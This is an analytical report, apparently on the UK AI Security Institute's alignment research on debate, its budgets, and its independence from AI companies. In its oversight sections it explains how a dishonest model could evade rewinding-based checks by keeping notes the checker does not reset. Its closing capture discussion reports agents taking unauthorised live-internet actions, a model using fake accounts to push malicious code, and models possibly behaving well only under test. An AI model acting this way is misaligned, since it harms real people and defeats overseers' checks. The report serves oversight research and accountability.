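The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Lijie Chen at Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas, found and corrected the mistake and became co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after the original. In an interview with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

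### Later theory

The researchers who corrected the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen to design simpler rules for the same class of problems, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks her claim into pieces and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ for her argument, and if it is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a piece at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues on that piece. A person checks the last piece. Bob never needs to know which piece is false.

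In one of their examples, Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim. If she is lying and fewer than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must fail to support it, so one random check has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. Suppose there are 99 papers, each paper rests on 99 further claims in the same way, and each of those rests on 99 more. That makes about 970,000 claims at the lowest level. One debate still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, so 200 debates would catch her more than 95 per cent of the time.

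Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would make it harder to train.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgement as a black box, which one can consult but not look inside. For the 100-step chain, Bob and the judge would together have to check at least 80 steps to be right nine times out of ten. Cleverer rules of the same kind will therefore not make long, fragile arguments much easier to check. That would require a realistic way to look inside the black box, and Li and colleagues doubt that the known mathematical methods for doing so could apply to people.

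Researchers funded by the Alignment Project reached a similar limit with a different method. Debate needs at least one of the two systems to argue for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses a single untrusted system, as does the paper it builds on, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). The system does a long calculation that consults a black box many times, and it commits to all the answers it received. If a small share of wrong answers would not change the result, a false result requires a larger share, and a few random checks will probably find a wrong answer.

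A dishonest AI model could evade the checks by adapting each answer to earlier questions. Guan and colleagues prevent this by saving the model's state and restoring it before every question, so that it has no memory of the others. This is easy to do because the model is software. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't reset.

They tested the method with a small image classifier as the black box, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The calculations called the classifier between 256 and about 67 million times. Across that range, the checker needed a median of about 76 calls, with a chance of error of roughly one in a trillion. The method saved time only when the calculation involved more than about seven million calls, and for the largest calculation it took an eighth as long as doing the calculation directly. This is a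 toy problem, but the protocol ran, whereas most of this theory has not been run.

Other recent papers address what the theorems leave out. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving, Simon Marshall and others, is part of the work on how much human input debate needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), funded through Australia's AI Safety Institute, points out that two debaters can follow the rules honestly and still reveal information they shouldn't. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should put learning at the centre of the subject. That criticism concerns the weakest part of the safety case, since a proof that honesty wins is of little use if training never finds the honest strategy.

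### Experiments

In its 2025 agenda, the institute also asked for experiments to test whether debate improves judgement, whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium, whether instability is a real problem, and whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted. This half of the programme has produced much less.

Most of the evidence comes from the wider field and is about whether debate improves judgement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. Some of the human judges held mainstream views and others were sceptics, and the AI judges played people with similar beliefs and backgrounds. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time and the AI judges 78.5 per cent.

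*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. The experimenters gave the AI judges their mistaken beliefs through written instructions, so the judges may have kept those beliefs partly because they were following instructions. If the finding holds up, it matters because developers would like to save money by using weak models as judges instead of people.

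There is also a problem with how researchers usually test debate. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive results come from experiments in which the judge cannot see the debaters' reference material. Hiding a document is an easy way to make a judge weaker than the debaters, but it does not reproduce the difficulty of the grid program, whose judge could read every line and still not understand it.

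UK AISI's own experiments have mostly concerned other questions about honesty. Irving told 80,000 Hours that David Africa at the institute had found that training a model to behave consistently can make its written reasoning harder for people to follow. A gentler method, which only matched the statistics of the model's behaviour in different situations, largely avoided this. In 2026 Irving co-wrote a post on lie detectors for language models. To test a detector, researchers need a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says. Most existing test models did not meet that standard, so he and his co-authors trained their own.

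The AI Security Institute's index of posts up to October 2026 lists no experiments on debate, although the alignment team may have reported some only in papers. The most important missing experiment would measure how stable real arguments are. Theorists now know that ρ is critical and have calculated it for votes and chains, but not for a typical legal opinion or safety report.

### The people and their tools

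On paper, the alignment team covers the mix of disciplines that Kelly wanted, since its agenda calls for experiments in machine learning and cognitive science as well as theory. Cognitive scientists belong in the group because every debate ends with a human judgement. If people repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, a debater could learn to exploit it.

In practice, the main results came largely from people outside the institute. Prover-estimator debate had three original authors, and only Irving worked at the institute. The other two, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, were at Google DeepMind. In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau, then at UK AISI, said Brown-Cohen led the work. University researchers corrected the theorem, and the later protocol has four authors, none of whom works for the institute.

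The institute's staff still made an important contribution by describing what a useful result would look like. Buhl discussed with the authors how the protocol would fit into a safety case, and Hilton, Pfau and Marshall commented on the paper in detail. Irving and Marshall also argued that a proof about checking AI systems has to treat human judgement as a black box and hold whatever the box contains, because nobody can write down how human judgement works. Some of the most famous theorems in the field don't meet this requirement. Guan and colleagues cite it and designed their method to meet it.

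The engineers' best-known contribution is Inspect, an open-source tool for testing language models, which UK AISI released in spring 2024. It can run multi-turn conversations, let a model use tools, and have one model grade another's work. The institute built it for evaluations, but debate experiments need the same features. Engineers have since added a library of ready-made tests, secure environments for AI agents, and Inspect Scout, which helps researchers analyse long transcripts. Sharing these tools lets researchers test new ideas about honesty without first building their own software.

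A 2026 UK AISI job advertisement for the Model Transparency team, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, gives some idea of how scientists and engineers work together there. The team, which Irving also advised, studies whether people can still oversee models that hide their reasoning or notice that they are in a test. Scientists design the experiments and write up the results, while engineers build the systems that run the experiments. Scientists also have to write code, engineers have to understand research, and the team welcomes people anywhere between the two roles.

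### How close this comes to Bell Labs

The most obvious difference is size. The alignment team had perhaps ten people, while Bell Labs' Research Area had roughly 850. Three people can prove an important theorem, but in a small team they are less likely to have a colleague who spots a mistake in it. The mistake in prover-estimator debate may have lasted longer for that reason.

Only some of this research happens in one place. The Model Transparency team asks its staff to come in three days a week, mostly to an office in central London, so its scientists and engineers meet in person. The debate theorists were spread across a government institute, a company and universities in Texas and California. They still made good progress, which counts against the idea that such work needs a single building. However, pure mathematics is easy to do remotely. The work of connecting the mathematics to experiments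 has lagged, and sharing a building would probably help most there.

Resolution's founders give an example from their own collaboration. Timaeus, the research group that joined with the UK AISI researchers, studies how neural networks learn. Its theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate might supply that aim, but its designers need to know which strategies a network can learn. The founders say this collaboration was one of their main reasons for joining forces. So the institute brought theorists and experimenters into contact, and several of them concluded that they needed to work more closely together.

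Bell Labs was much better placed than UK AISI to use its results, since one of its owners made the telephone equipment. UK AISI does not build frontier models, so a theorem about debate matters in practice only if a company applies it. Irving told 80,000 Hours he hopes that researchers at Resolution will show in a simple setting that one training method succeeds and another fails, and that a company will then try the successful one on its own systems, parts of which outsiders cannot see.

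The institute does have some contact with the companies through its Model Transparency staff, who review developers' safety cases and help them improve their alignment tests. The staff could pass on new ideas this way, but a company doesn't have to adopt an idea, even if it likes it.

### Whether the theory has changed how companies train models

Critics can fairly object that this research has not yet changed how companies train frontier models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols (the family of methods that includes debate) in production. Companies keep much of their training secret, so undocumented cases may exist. But Irving says that none of the methods now in use provably works at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model.

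Li and colleagues cite one published example, from 2025, that comes close to debate. During large-scale training, one model criticised mathematical proofs and another criticised the criticism. Two opposed critics can evidently be useful in training, but this is not one of the new protocols, and it comes from mathematics, where arguments are fragile and the debate theorems help least.

A defender of the team can point out that its agenda is only 19 months old and that Kelly gave his researchers no timetable. Companies also have little reason to adopt a defence against obfuscated arguments while their models still lose track of a debate after a few turns. Some results are useful before anyone trains a model with them. Li and colleagues' lower bound, for example, gives developers a reason not to rely on debate for any task where one hidden error ruins the answer.

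This is a good defence if there is plenty of time. Irving himself thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, and a theory that takes a decade to reach practice would come too late. He hopes AI systems will speed up the work, since computers can check proofs, which lets models practise on them without supervision. UK AISI's alignment team has examined the broader plan of having AI agents do alignment research, and Resolution's founders admit they are not confident it will work in time. Choosing the right theorem to prove still takes judgement, and mistakes there are hard to catch.

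Companies could try parts of this theory before it is complete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the features of their protocol that could be used in an experiment. For example, the system defending an answer chooses which point to pursue, and its opponent gives probabilities instead of having to name the flaw. A developer could test both features on current models, and the results would begin to show whether the theory describes real debates.

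## How long public money lasts

Finishing the theory of debate and testing it on real models could take longer than the period covered by any budget UK AISI has had so far. Such research needs enough money each year to pay for people and computers. It also needs a commitment long enough that someone will risk starting work with no result due for years, and managers who can move money when one project fails and another looks promising. Bell Labs, which was funded by telephone bills, largely gave its researchers all three.

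### The UK institute's budget

In April 2023 ministers announced an initial £100 million, a large sum for a new government team, for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became UK AISI that November. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports £66 million per financial year and "long-term resourcing commitments", but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocated the £66 million only for 2025/26, which ended in March 2026. In its *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*, DSIT (2025) then gave the institute £60 million a year for the next four years, £240 million in all, "to maintain current operations".

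That was a cut of 9 per cent before inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about what £55 million bought in 2025/26. The same plan raises the budget of ARIA, the research agency that helped pay for the Alignment Project, from £184 million to £400 million over the period, and the department said it would look for chances to add more. UK AISI gets about 0.4 per cent of the department's £58.5 billion for research and development. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* puts about £14.5 billion into curiosity-driven research over the same four years, 60 times the institute's total.

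The department's annual report and accounts, published in July (DSIT, 2026), repeat the £240 million figure but do not list the institute separately in their breakdown of actual spending by main area. The £66 million is therefore the department's planned spending, and the institute may have spent more or less.

Four years is a long commitment by the recent standards of British science. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) notes that this was the first multi-year budget since 2022 and welcomes the added security. The Treasury agrees departments' spending limits at spending reviews every few years, and Parliament votes on the money annually. According to a memorandum to Parliament by DSIT (2026), the 2025 review did not set the department's day-to-day budget for 2029/30. Research counts as investment, which is presumably why the institute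 has a figure for that year. The same memorandum lists a 2024 government announcement of ten-year research budgets, so ministers accept that some research needs a longer horizon than four years.

DSIT calls the four-year figures a guide, which is weaker than a promise. It can move some money between years, reallocate what a programme does not spend, and "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". These powers are sensible for a budget of £58.5 billion, but a ten-year project on debate would appear to be failing that test for most of its life.

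Whether the freedom to move money helps or hurts researchers depends on who has it. The department's plan gives the institute one sum and does not divide it between testing and alignment. The institute's leaders can therefore probably fund a promising idea without going to the Treasury first, but they can just as easily move money from alignment to testing before a busy month of model releases.

In 2026 a new government moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported, so the department that drew up the four-year plan no longer runs the institute.

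### The October 2026 allocations

The new government then announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Four days later, the Chancellor, John Healey, presented his Budget. Koopman reported in *Budget 2026* (2026) that it included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, with the institute's £120 million as part of that total.

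The Treasury's entry for the institute gives no period for the £120 million, so the yearly increase is unclear. Some neighbouring items do have one, such as the £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute listed in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If UK AISI spreads its £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, and the earlier plan still holds, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it spreads the money over two years, its budget will rise to £120 million a year.

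It is also unclear how much of the money will reach alignment research. HM Treasury says the investment will keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's abilities and risks, through testing, research and technical standards. About a tenth of technical staff seem to work on alignment. If a similar share of the £120 million goes to it, that is £12 million. This would be a welcome addition for a team of perhaps ten people, but ministers could reasonably expect all the money to pay for tests.

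The same Budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The unit might take some urgent work from UK AISI and leave its researchers more time, but it might also compete with the institute for the same engineers.

The increase helps the institute, but it also shows how quickly these plans change. In October 2025 the government planned a small cut followed by four flat years. A year later it announced enough money to raise the annual budget by two-thirds, if the money lasts three years. A later Chancellor could reverse that just as quickly. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that the government will set out its longer-term vision in a 10 Year Plan and at the next spending review, and either could change the institute's figures before 2030. It also reports that debt interest will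 cost an average of £14 billion a year more than the spring forecast, which could make the next review harder.

### CAISI's budget

CAISI has much less. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though NIST can spend less. The spending law of March 2024 had allowed the same amount for the centre's first year, and a stopgap law then kept most agencies near their 2024 levels throughout fiscal 2025. If a technical expert costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for about 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing.

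A bill to put the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and could appropriate less or none. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Even $100 million a year would have paid for the centre's existing duties, which do not include long-term alignment research.

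American researchers also cannot be sure of receiving money that Congress has already approved. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, describes a July hearing at which lawmakers asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants from the National Science Foundation. Kratsios said he did not know the details. He expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027, while $5 billion from the foundation, NASA and other agencies would go to promoting the use of AI in science. None of this concerns CAISI directly, but it suggests that an American programme could lose funding that Congress had approved. A UK programme with a four-year plan also faces this risk, though probably less often.

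### How the sums compare

In the mid-1960s the Bell System took in about $11 billion a year. Based on its spending shares at the time, it spent about $310 million of that on research and development, including about $37 million on research alone. Consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since then, so in today's money Bell Labs cost more than $3 billion a year, of which research was nearly $400 million. These figures are rough, and they would be higher if adjusted for growth in scientists' pay instead of consumer prices.

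OpenAI reportedly spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025 alone, and has probably increased its spending since.

| Body | US$ million a year | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs, research only, mid-1960s | about 390 in today's money | No end date |
| UK AISI, plan of October 2025 | about 80 | To March 2030, as a guide |
| UK AISI with the extra £120 million, if spread over three years | about 134 | Not stated |
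| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | up to 10 | One year |
| CAISI under the pending bill | 20 | To 2032, subject to a vote each year |
| OpenAI, all research and development, 2025 | about 6,700 in six months | At the company's discretion |

UK AISI's £60 million a year is about a fifth of what Bell Labs spent on research. But Bell's figure excludes product development, whereas most of UK AISI's money pays for testing and other work. If alignment gets a tenth of the £60 million, it has about $8 million a year, or a fiftieth of Bell's research budget. This comparison exaggerates the gap for a group that works mainly on theory, because Bell also had to equip physics and chemistry laboratories.

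### The chance of lasting ten years

The number of funding reviews matters as well as the amount of funding. Suppose an alignment programme needs ten years, its funder reviews it every year, and each review carries a 10 per cent chance of cancellation. The programme's chance of surviving all ten reviews is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the funder holds only three reviews, each with the same risk, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

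Congress decides CAISI's funding every year, so CAISI is closer to the case with ten reviews. UK AISI is closer to the case with three, because Parliament's yearly vote normally follows the limits set in the last spending review. But a Budget can change the institute's funding between reviews, as happened in October.

The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. At 2 per cent, the programme would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten reviews and a 94 per cent chance of surviving three, so annual funding would do much less harm.

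The calculation also assumes that every review carries the same risk. A spending review reopens questions that an annual vote usually does not, and more political change builds up in three years than in one. If each of the three reviews carried a 30 per cent risk, the programme's chance of survival would be 0.7³, or 34 per cent, about the same as with ten annual reviews at 10 per cent. Longer settlements help only if the extra risk at each review does not outweigh the benefit of having fewer reviews.

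Reviews may not be independent either. The same minister may make several decisions in a row, and a programme with powerful supporters this year will probably have them next year. If half of all programmes had lasting support and faced a 1 per cent risk at each review, while the other half lacked it and faced 19 per cent, the average risk at the first review would still be 10 per cent. On average, 51 per cent of programmes would survive ten reviews and 75 per cent would survive three. The advantage of having three reviews instead of ten would fall from 38 percentage points to 24.

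Because these differences last, a programme's survival is evidence that it has support. UK AISI has survived at least three funding decisions since it opened: the 2025/26 settlement, the four-year plan and the October Budget. That is encouraging, but a programme with a 30 per cent risk of being ended at each decision would survive all three about one time in three.

Alignment research may be at greater risk from shifting priorities within an institute than from outright cancellation. UK AISI could keep all its money for ten years while its alignment team shrank to nothing, without the change appearing in the department's figures. But an alignment programme that ends after six years leaves more behind than a half-built telescope does. Its published theorems remain true, and researchers can continue the work elsewhere, as Resolution's founders are doing with ideas they developed at UK AISI.

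### Are public budgets too small and too short?

The institutes' budgets are tiny beside those of the AI companies, and even a good settlement ends long before a difficult theory is likely to be complete. Both are reasons to doubt that governments can pay for another Bell Labs, and both apply to CAISI. Whether UK AISI could become a lab like that depends on what the money has to buy and where else researchers could get it.

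Theoretical research costs far less than training frontier models. If each person cost £200,000 a year, including overheads, a group of 50 theorists and engineers would cost £10 million a year. That is a sixth of the UK AI Security Institute's planned annual budget of £60 million, for a group about five times the size of its present alignment team. Experiments would add to the cost, as would the extra computing power for theorists who rely on AI systems to search for proofs. The institute has priority access to public supercomputers in a programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which should cover a lot of work on smaller models, but not training a frontier model from scratch to find out whether debate works at full scale. Even so, the planned budget is enough for a serious theoretical programme if the institute chooses to spend it that way.

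Other funders do not offer much more security than government departments, which can cut programmes but rarely go bankrupt. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on aligning very capable systems and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy that supported AI safety, could not honour many of its grants after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed in November 2022. Bell Labs lost its secure income in a court settlement.

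Philanthropists can still make firmer commitments than the UK government has made to its institute. Resolution's guaranteed grant is larger than UK AISI's planned budget for a year, and all of it is for an organisation that works on alignment. DSIT's £240 million is larger than the grant but is not guaranteed, and most of it will probably go to testing. A researcher who wanted five secure years on one problem could reasonably prefer Resolution, at least until its grant runs down and it has to raise more.

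The government could offer similar security, as it already does for other things. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department had £21.7 billion of commitments under long-term contracts it could not cancel, equal to 34 per cent of its allocation up to 2028/29. For example, the allocation for the Met Office, Britain's weather service, rises from £327 million to £456 million in 2027/28 and then falls again, because the department is contractually obliged to make a payment on a supercomputer. UK AISI's alignment team has no comparable contract to protect its budget.

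The value of a long commitment also depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. If Irving is right that superintelligence will most likely come within two or three years, funding until 2030 lasts long enough, and the institute should worry more about spending the money quickly and well. If it takes 15 years, funding for alignment research will have to last through several spending reviews and probably several governments. Nobody knows which is right, but insuring against the longer wait would be fairly cheap. At £10 million a year, the extra £120 million announced in October would pay for the group of 50 for 12 years, before inflation.

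## Independence from AI companies

Supporters of public institutes often list independence from AI companies as a main advantage, and an institute may have some kinds of independence without others. For example, a government could pay 50 alignment researchers for 12 years, and they could still depend on the companies whose systems they study.

### Three kinds of insulation

A research group is insulated from a company to the extent that the company cannot influence what it studies, when it finishes or what it publishes. Three freedoms contribute to this:

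- **Freedom from product deadlines.** Nobody can take researchers off a project because a launch is near or a rival has released something.
- **Freedom to publish unwelcome results.** Researchers can publish findings that damage a company, which can neither stop them nor punish them for it.
- **Financial independence.** The group could lose everything a company gives it, including computing power and other help in kind, and still carry on with its main work.

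AT&T faced little competition, so Bell Labs rarely had to drop research to answer a rival's product. But it depended on AT&T and Western Electric for money, and its researchers could not safely publish whatever they found, as Noll learned when he calculated who was subsidising whose telephone calls. A tenured professor with a grant from an AI company is in nearly the opposite position, able to publish an embarrassing result and keep the job, but may lose the grant and the students it pays for.

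Bell Labs shows that people can do excellent science for decades in a company-owned laboratory. However, AT&T did not rely on its physicists to tell the public whether telephones were safe. An alignment researcher may discover that a company's product is dangerous, or that the training method the company relies on cannot work, so freedom to publish matters much more for alignment researchers than it did for most of the staff at Bell Labs.

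### What a public body gains

A government institute has no product to launch and no share price that a bad result could lower. Its theorists can spend years on alignment methods such as debate, which companies mostly neglect. Its testers can compare models from different companies. In July 2026, UK AISI gave the same hacking challenge to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The two companies would probably hesitate to share such models with each other.

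Public funders can also back work that might hurt the companies' business. UKRI is paying for two new AI laboratories. One, SOFAIR, led by University College London, will build open-source models, partly to make Britain less dependent on a few suppliers. The other, BOLD, led by Jakob Foerster at Oxford, will look for more efficient and open ways to build AI. Neither is mainly an alignment laboratory, but a company that sells access to closed models would have little reason to fund them.

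Testers are less free from deadlines than theorists. UK AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026. Anthropic chose the announcement date, and findings two months later would have been much less useful. As a public body, the institute has no product deadlines of its own, but its testers still have to work to the companies' schedules.

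### Company money and computing

Companies already pay for some public alignment research. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project would cover about 12 of the 60 grants at their average size. If OpenAI declined to contribute to a later fund, UK AISI would have to find another donor or support fewer projects. Losing the money would pose little threat to the institute itself, because it goes to outside researchers and equals about 8 per cent of one year's budget.

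A donor may also prefer some kinds of research to others. In the UK government announcement of the gift, Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that the fund complements the company's own alignment work and that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. A grantee's finding that one of OpenAI's assumptions was wrong would be a harder test of that commitment.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will rely much more heavily on companies, which could supply two-thirds of its resources. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced the lab on 24 October 2026. It will use advanced AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million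 in model credits, model access and technical support.

Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. The announcement also omitted the lab's director, site and start date, and the period the public £100 million has to cover.

The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit. It will presumably be legally separate from its donors, and public money could pay its staff if the donors withdrew. But credits for a company's model are useful only if the lab uses that model. Researchers who built their tools around Claude would lose their credits if they switched to another supplier, and might have to rebuild the tools. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

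This may not matter much for vaccines, which work or fail regardless of who supplied the computing. But the lab will also study biological risks created by advances in AI. It may have to judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models help people make weapons, while relying on those two companies for most of its resources. An alignment lab with the same funding would face this conflict in nearly all its experimental work.

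Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, pledged $250 million of computing over five years to British academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). That is $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's total of £27 million. Nvidia profits when the AI industry grows, but it has less at stake in whether one developer's model passes a test. Researchers can also use general computing power to run open-weight models, so they would depend less on any one developer.

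The October pledges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have a face value of about $520 million, compared with about $295 million in new government money for the biosecurity lab and UK AISI. British safety research is gaining resources quickly, but companies are supplying a large share of them.

### People who move between institutes and companies

UK AISI's roughly 100 employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from the institutes to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. A few well-known cases cannot show how common such moves are, or whether they affect anyone's work.

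Financial interests are the easiest conflict to remove. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and approaching $900 billion by May 2026, according to The Star. A stake that kept pace would have grown more than 200-fold.

Testers can sell their shares in an AI company to deal with past ties, but the prospect of a future job there is harder to control. A tester who hopes to join Anthropic next year might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it. They might also want to impress Anthropic by finding a serious flaw that its own staff missed. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the company values good testing more than good publicity.

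People with links to AI companies can still argue for outside scrutiny of them. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. The following year, he told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

### The Clifford case

Parliament gained a reason to examine these conflicts in September 2026, when Matt Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. Clifford had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and was chair of the research agency ARIA, a post he planned to keep.

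Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. She asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, what assessment it had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (standing aside from particular decisions).

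Clifford decided to resign two days later. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026) notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the same facts fit both accounts. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

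The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed them under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that he could stay if he stood aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. Clifford would now remain chair until 6 November under stricter rules. He had to stay out of funding decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the rules.

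McDonald also asked his officials to look for ways to handle conflicts of interest better. He did not answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

Nobody has shown that Clifford favoured Anthropic. The officials' judgement that recusal would be enough was weak, and it lasted less than a week after the public learned of the job. Recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions. A chair who has to leave every discussion of AI cannot do much of the job, and still knows what the agency is planning.

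The case also shows an advantage of public bodies. Onwurah could demand an explanation because ARIA spends taxpayers' money, and within two weeks a minister had published the dates and the rules. The chair of a private research non-profit could take a similar job without having to explain it to Parliament.

### The capture argument

Capture is what happens when an industry comes to influence the public body that is supposed to watch it. The argument that AI institutes are open to capture has three premises and a conclusion:

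1. The institutes depend on AI companies for things they cannot easily replace, such as early access to models.
2. This dependence gives their staff a reason to please the companies.
3. Staff act on that reason by softening their findings. They might choose gentler tests, write a mild report or leave it unpublished.
4. So the institutes' findings about their partners are less trustworthy than those of a body that did not need the companies.

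Premise 1 is largely true of testing. UK AISI has no regulatory powers and gets early access to models through voluntary agreements, so its testers need the companies' goodwill. The government also wants other things from the companies. Its February 2025 press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth. But premise 1 is much weaker for alignment theory, because a mathematician who works on debate doesn't need early access to any company's model.

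Premise 2 is plausible, but staff have other incentives. An institute that never found anything wrong would soon struggle to justify its budget. The companies also gain from hearing criticism early. Xander Davies leads a team at UK AISI that attacks models' safeguards, and it took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. He told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back.

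The record so far gives little support to premise 3. UK AISI reports major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The best test of its willingness to criticise a partner was a summer 2026 cyber evaluation in which AI agents targeted real people and organisations. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and AISI disclosed the episode in its *Incident Report*.

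According to figures quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

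Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the Alignment Project, but UK AISI named both companies' models. It also exposed a failure in its own security. In October the institute and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they had detected that they were in a test. Anthropic would have good reason to prefer the first explanation, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is not safer. An institute controlled by the companies it tests would have been unlikely to argue the point in public.

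This evidence has limits. Real people had been targets, so the incident might have become public anyway. UK AISI also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. If it softened its findings, it would probably do so in that unpublished research, or in private discussions about a report's wording. Outsiders could learn more if a second team with no ties to the companies repeated a sample of the institute's tests.

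By 9 September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, the institute also did not get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until American officials had tested the models. Such a request would explain the later cases better than retaliation against the institute does, but it does not settle whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in retaliation.

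By 12 October UK AISI was evaluating the latest models again, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In the same announcement, Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The loss of access does not seem to have made the institute or its minister more deferential, but it showed how easily a company or a foreign government could put pressure on them.

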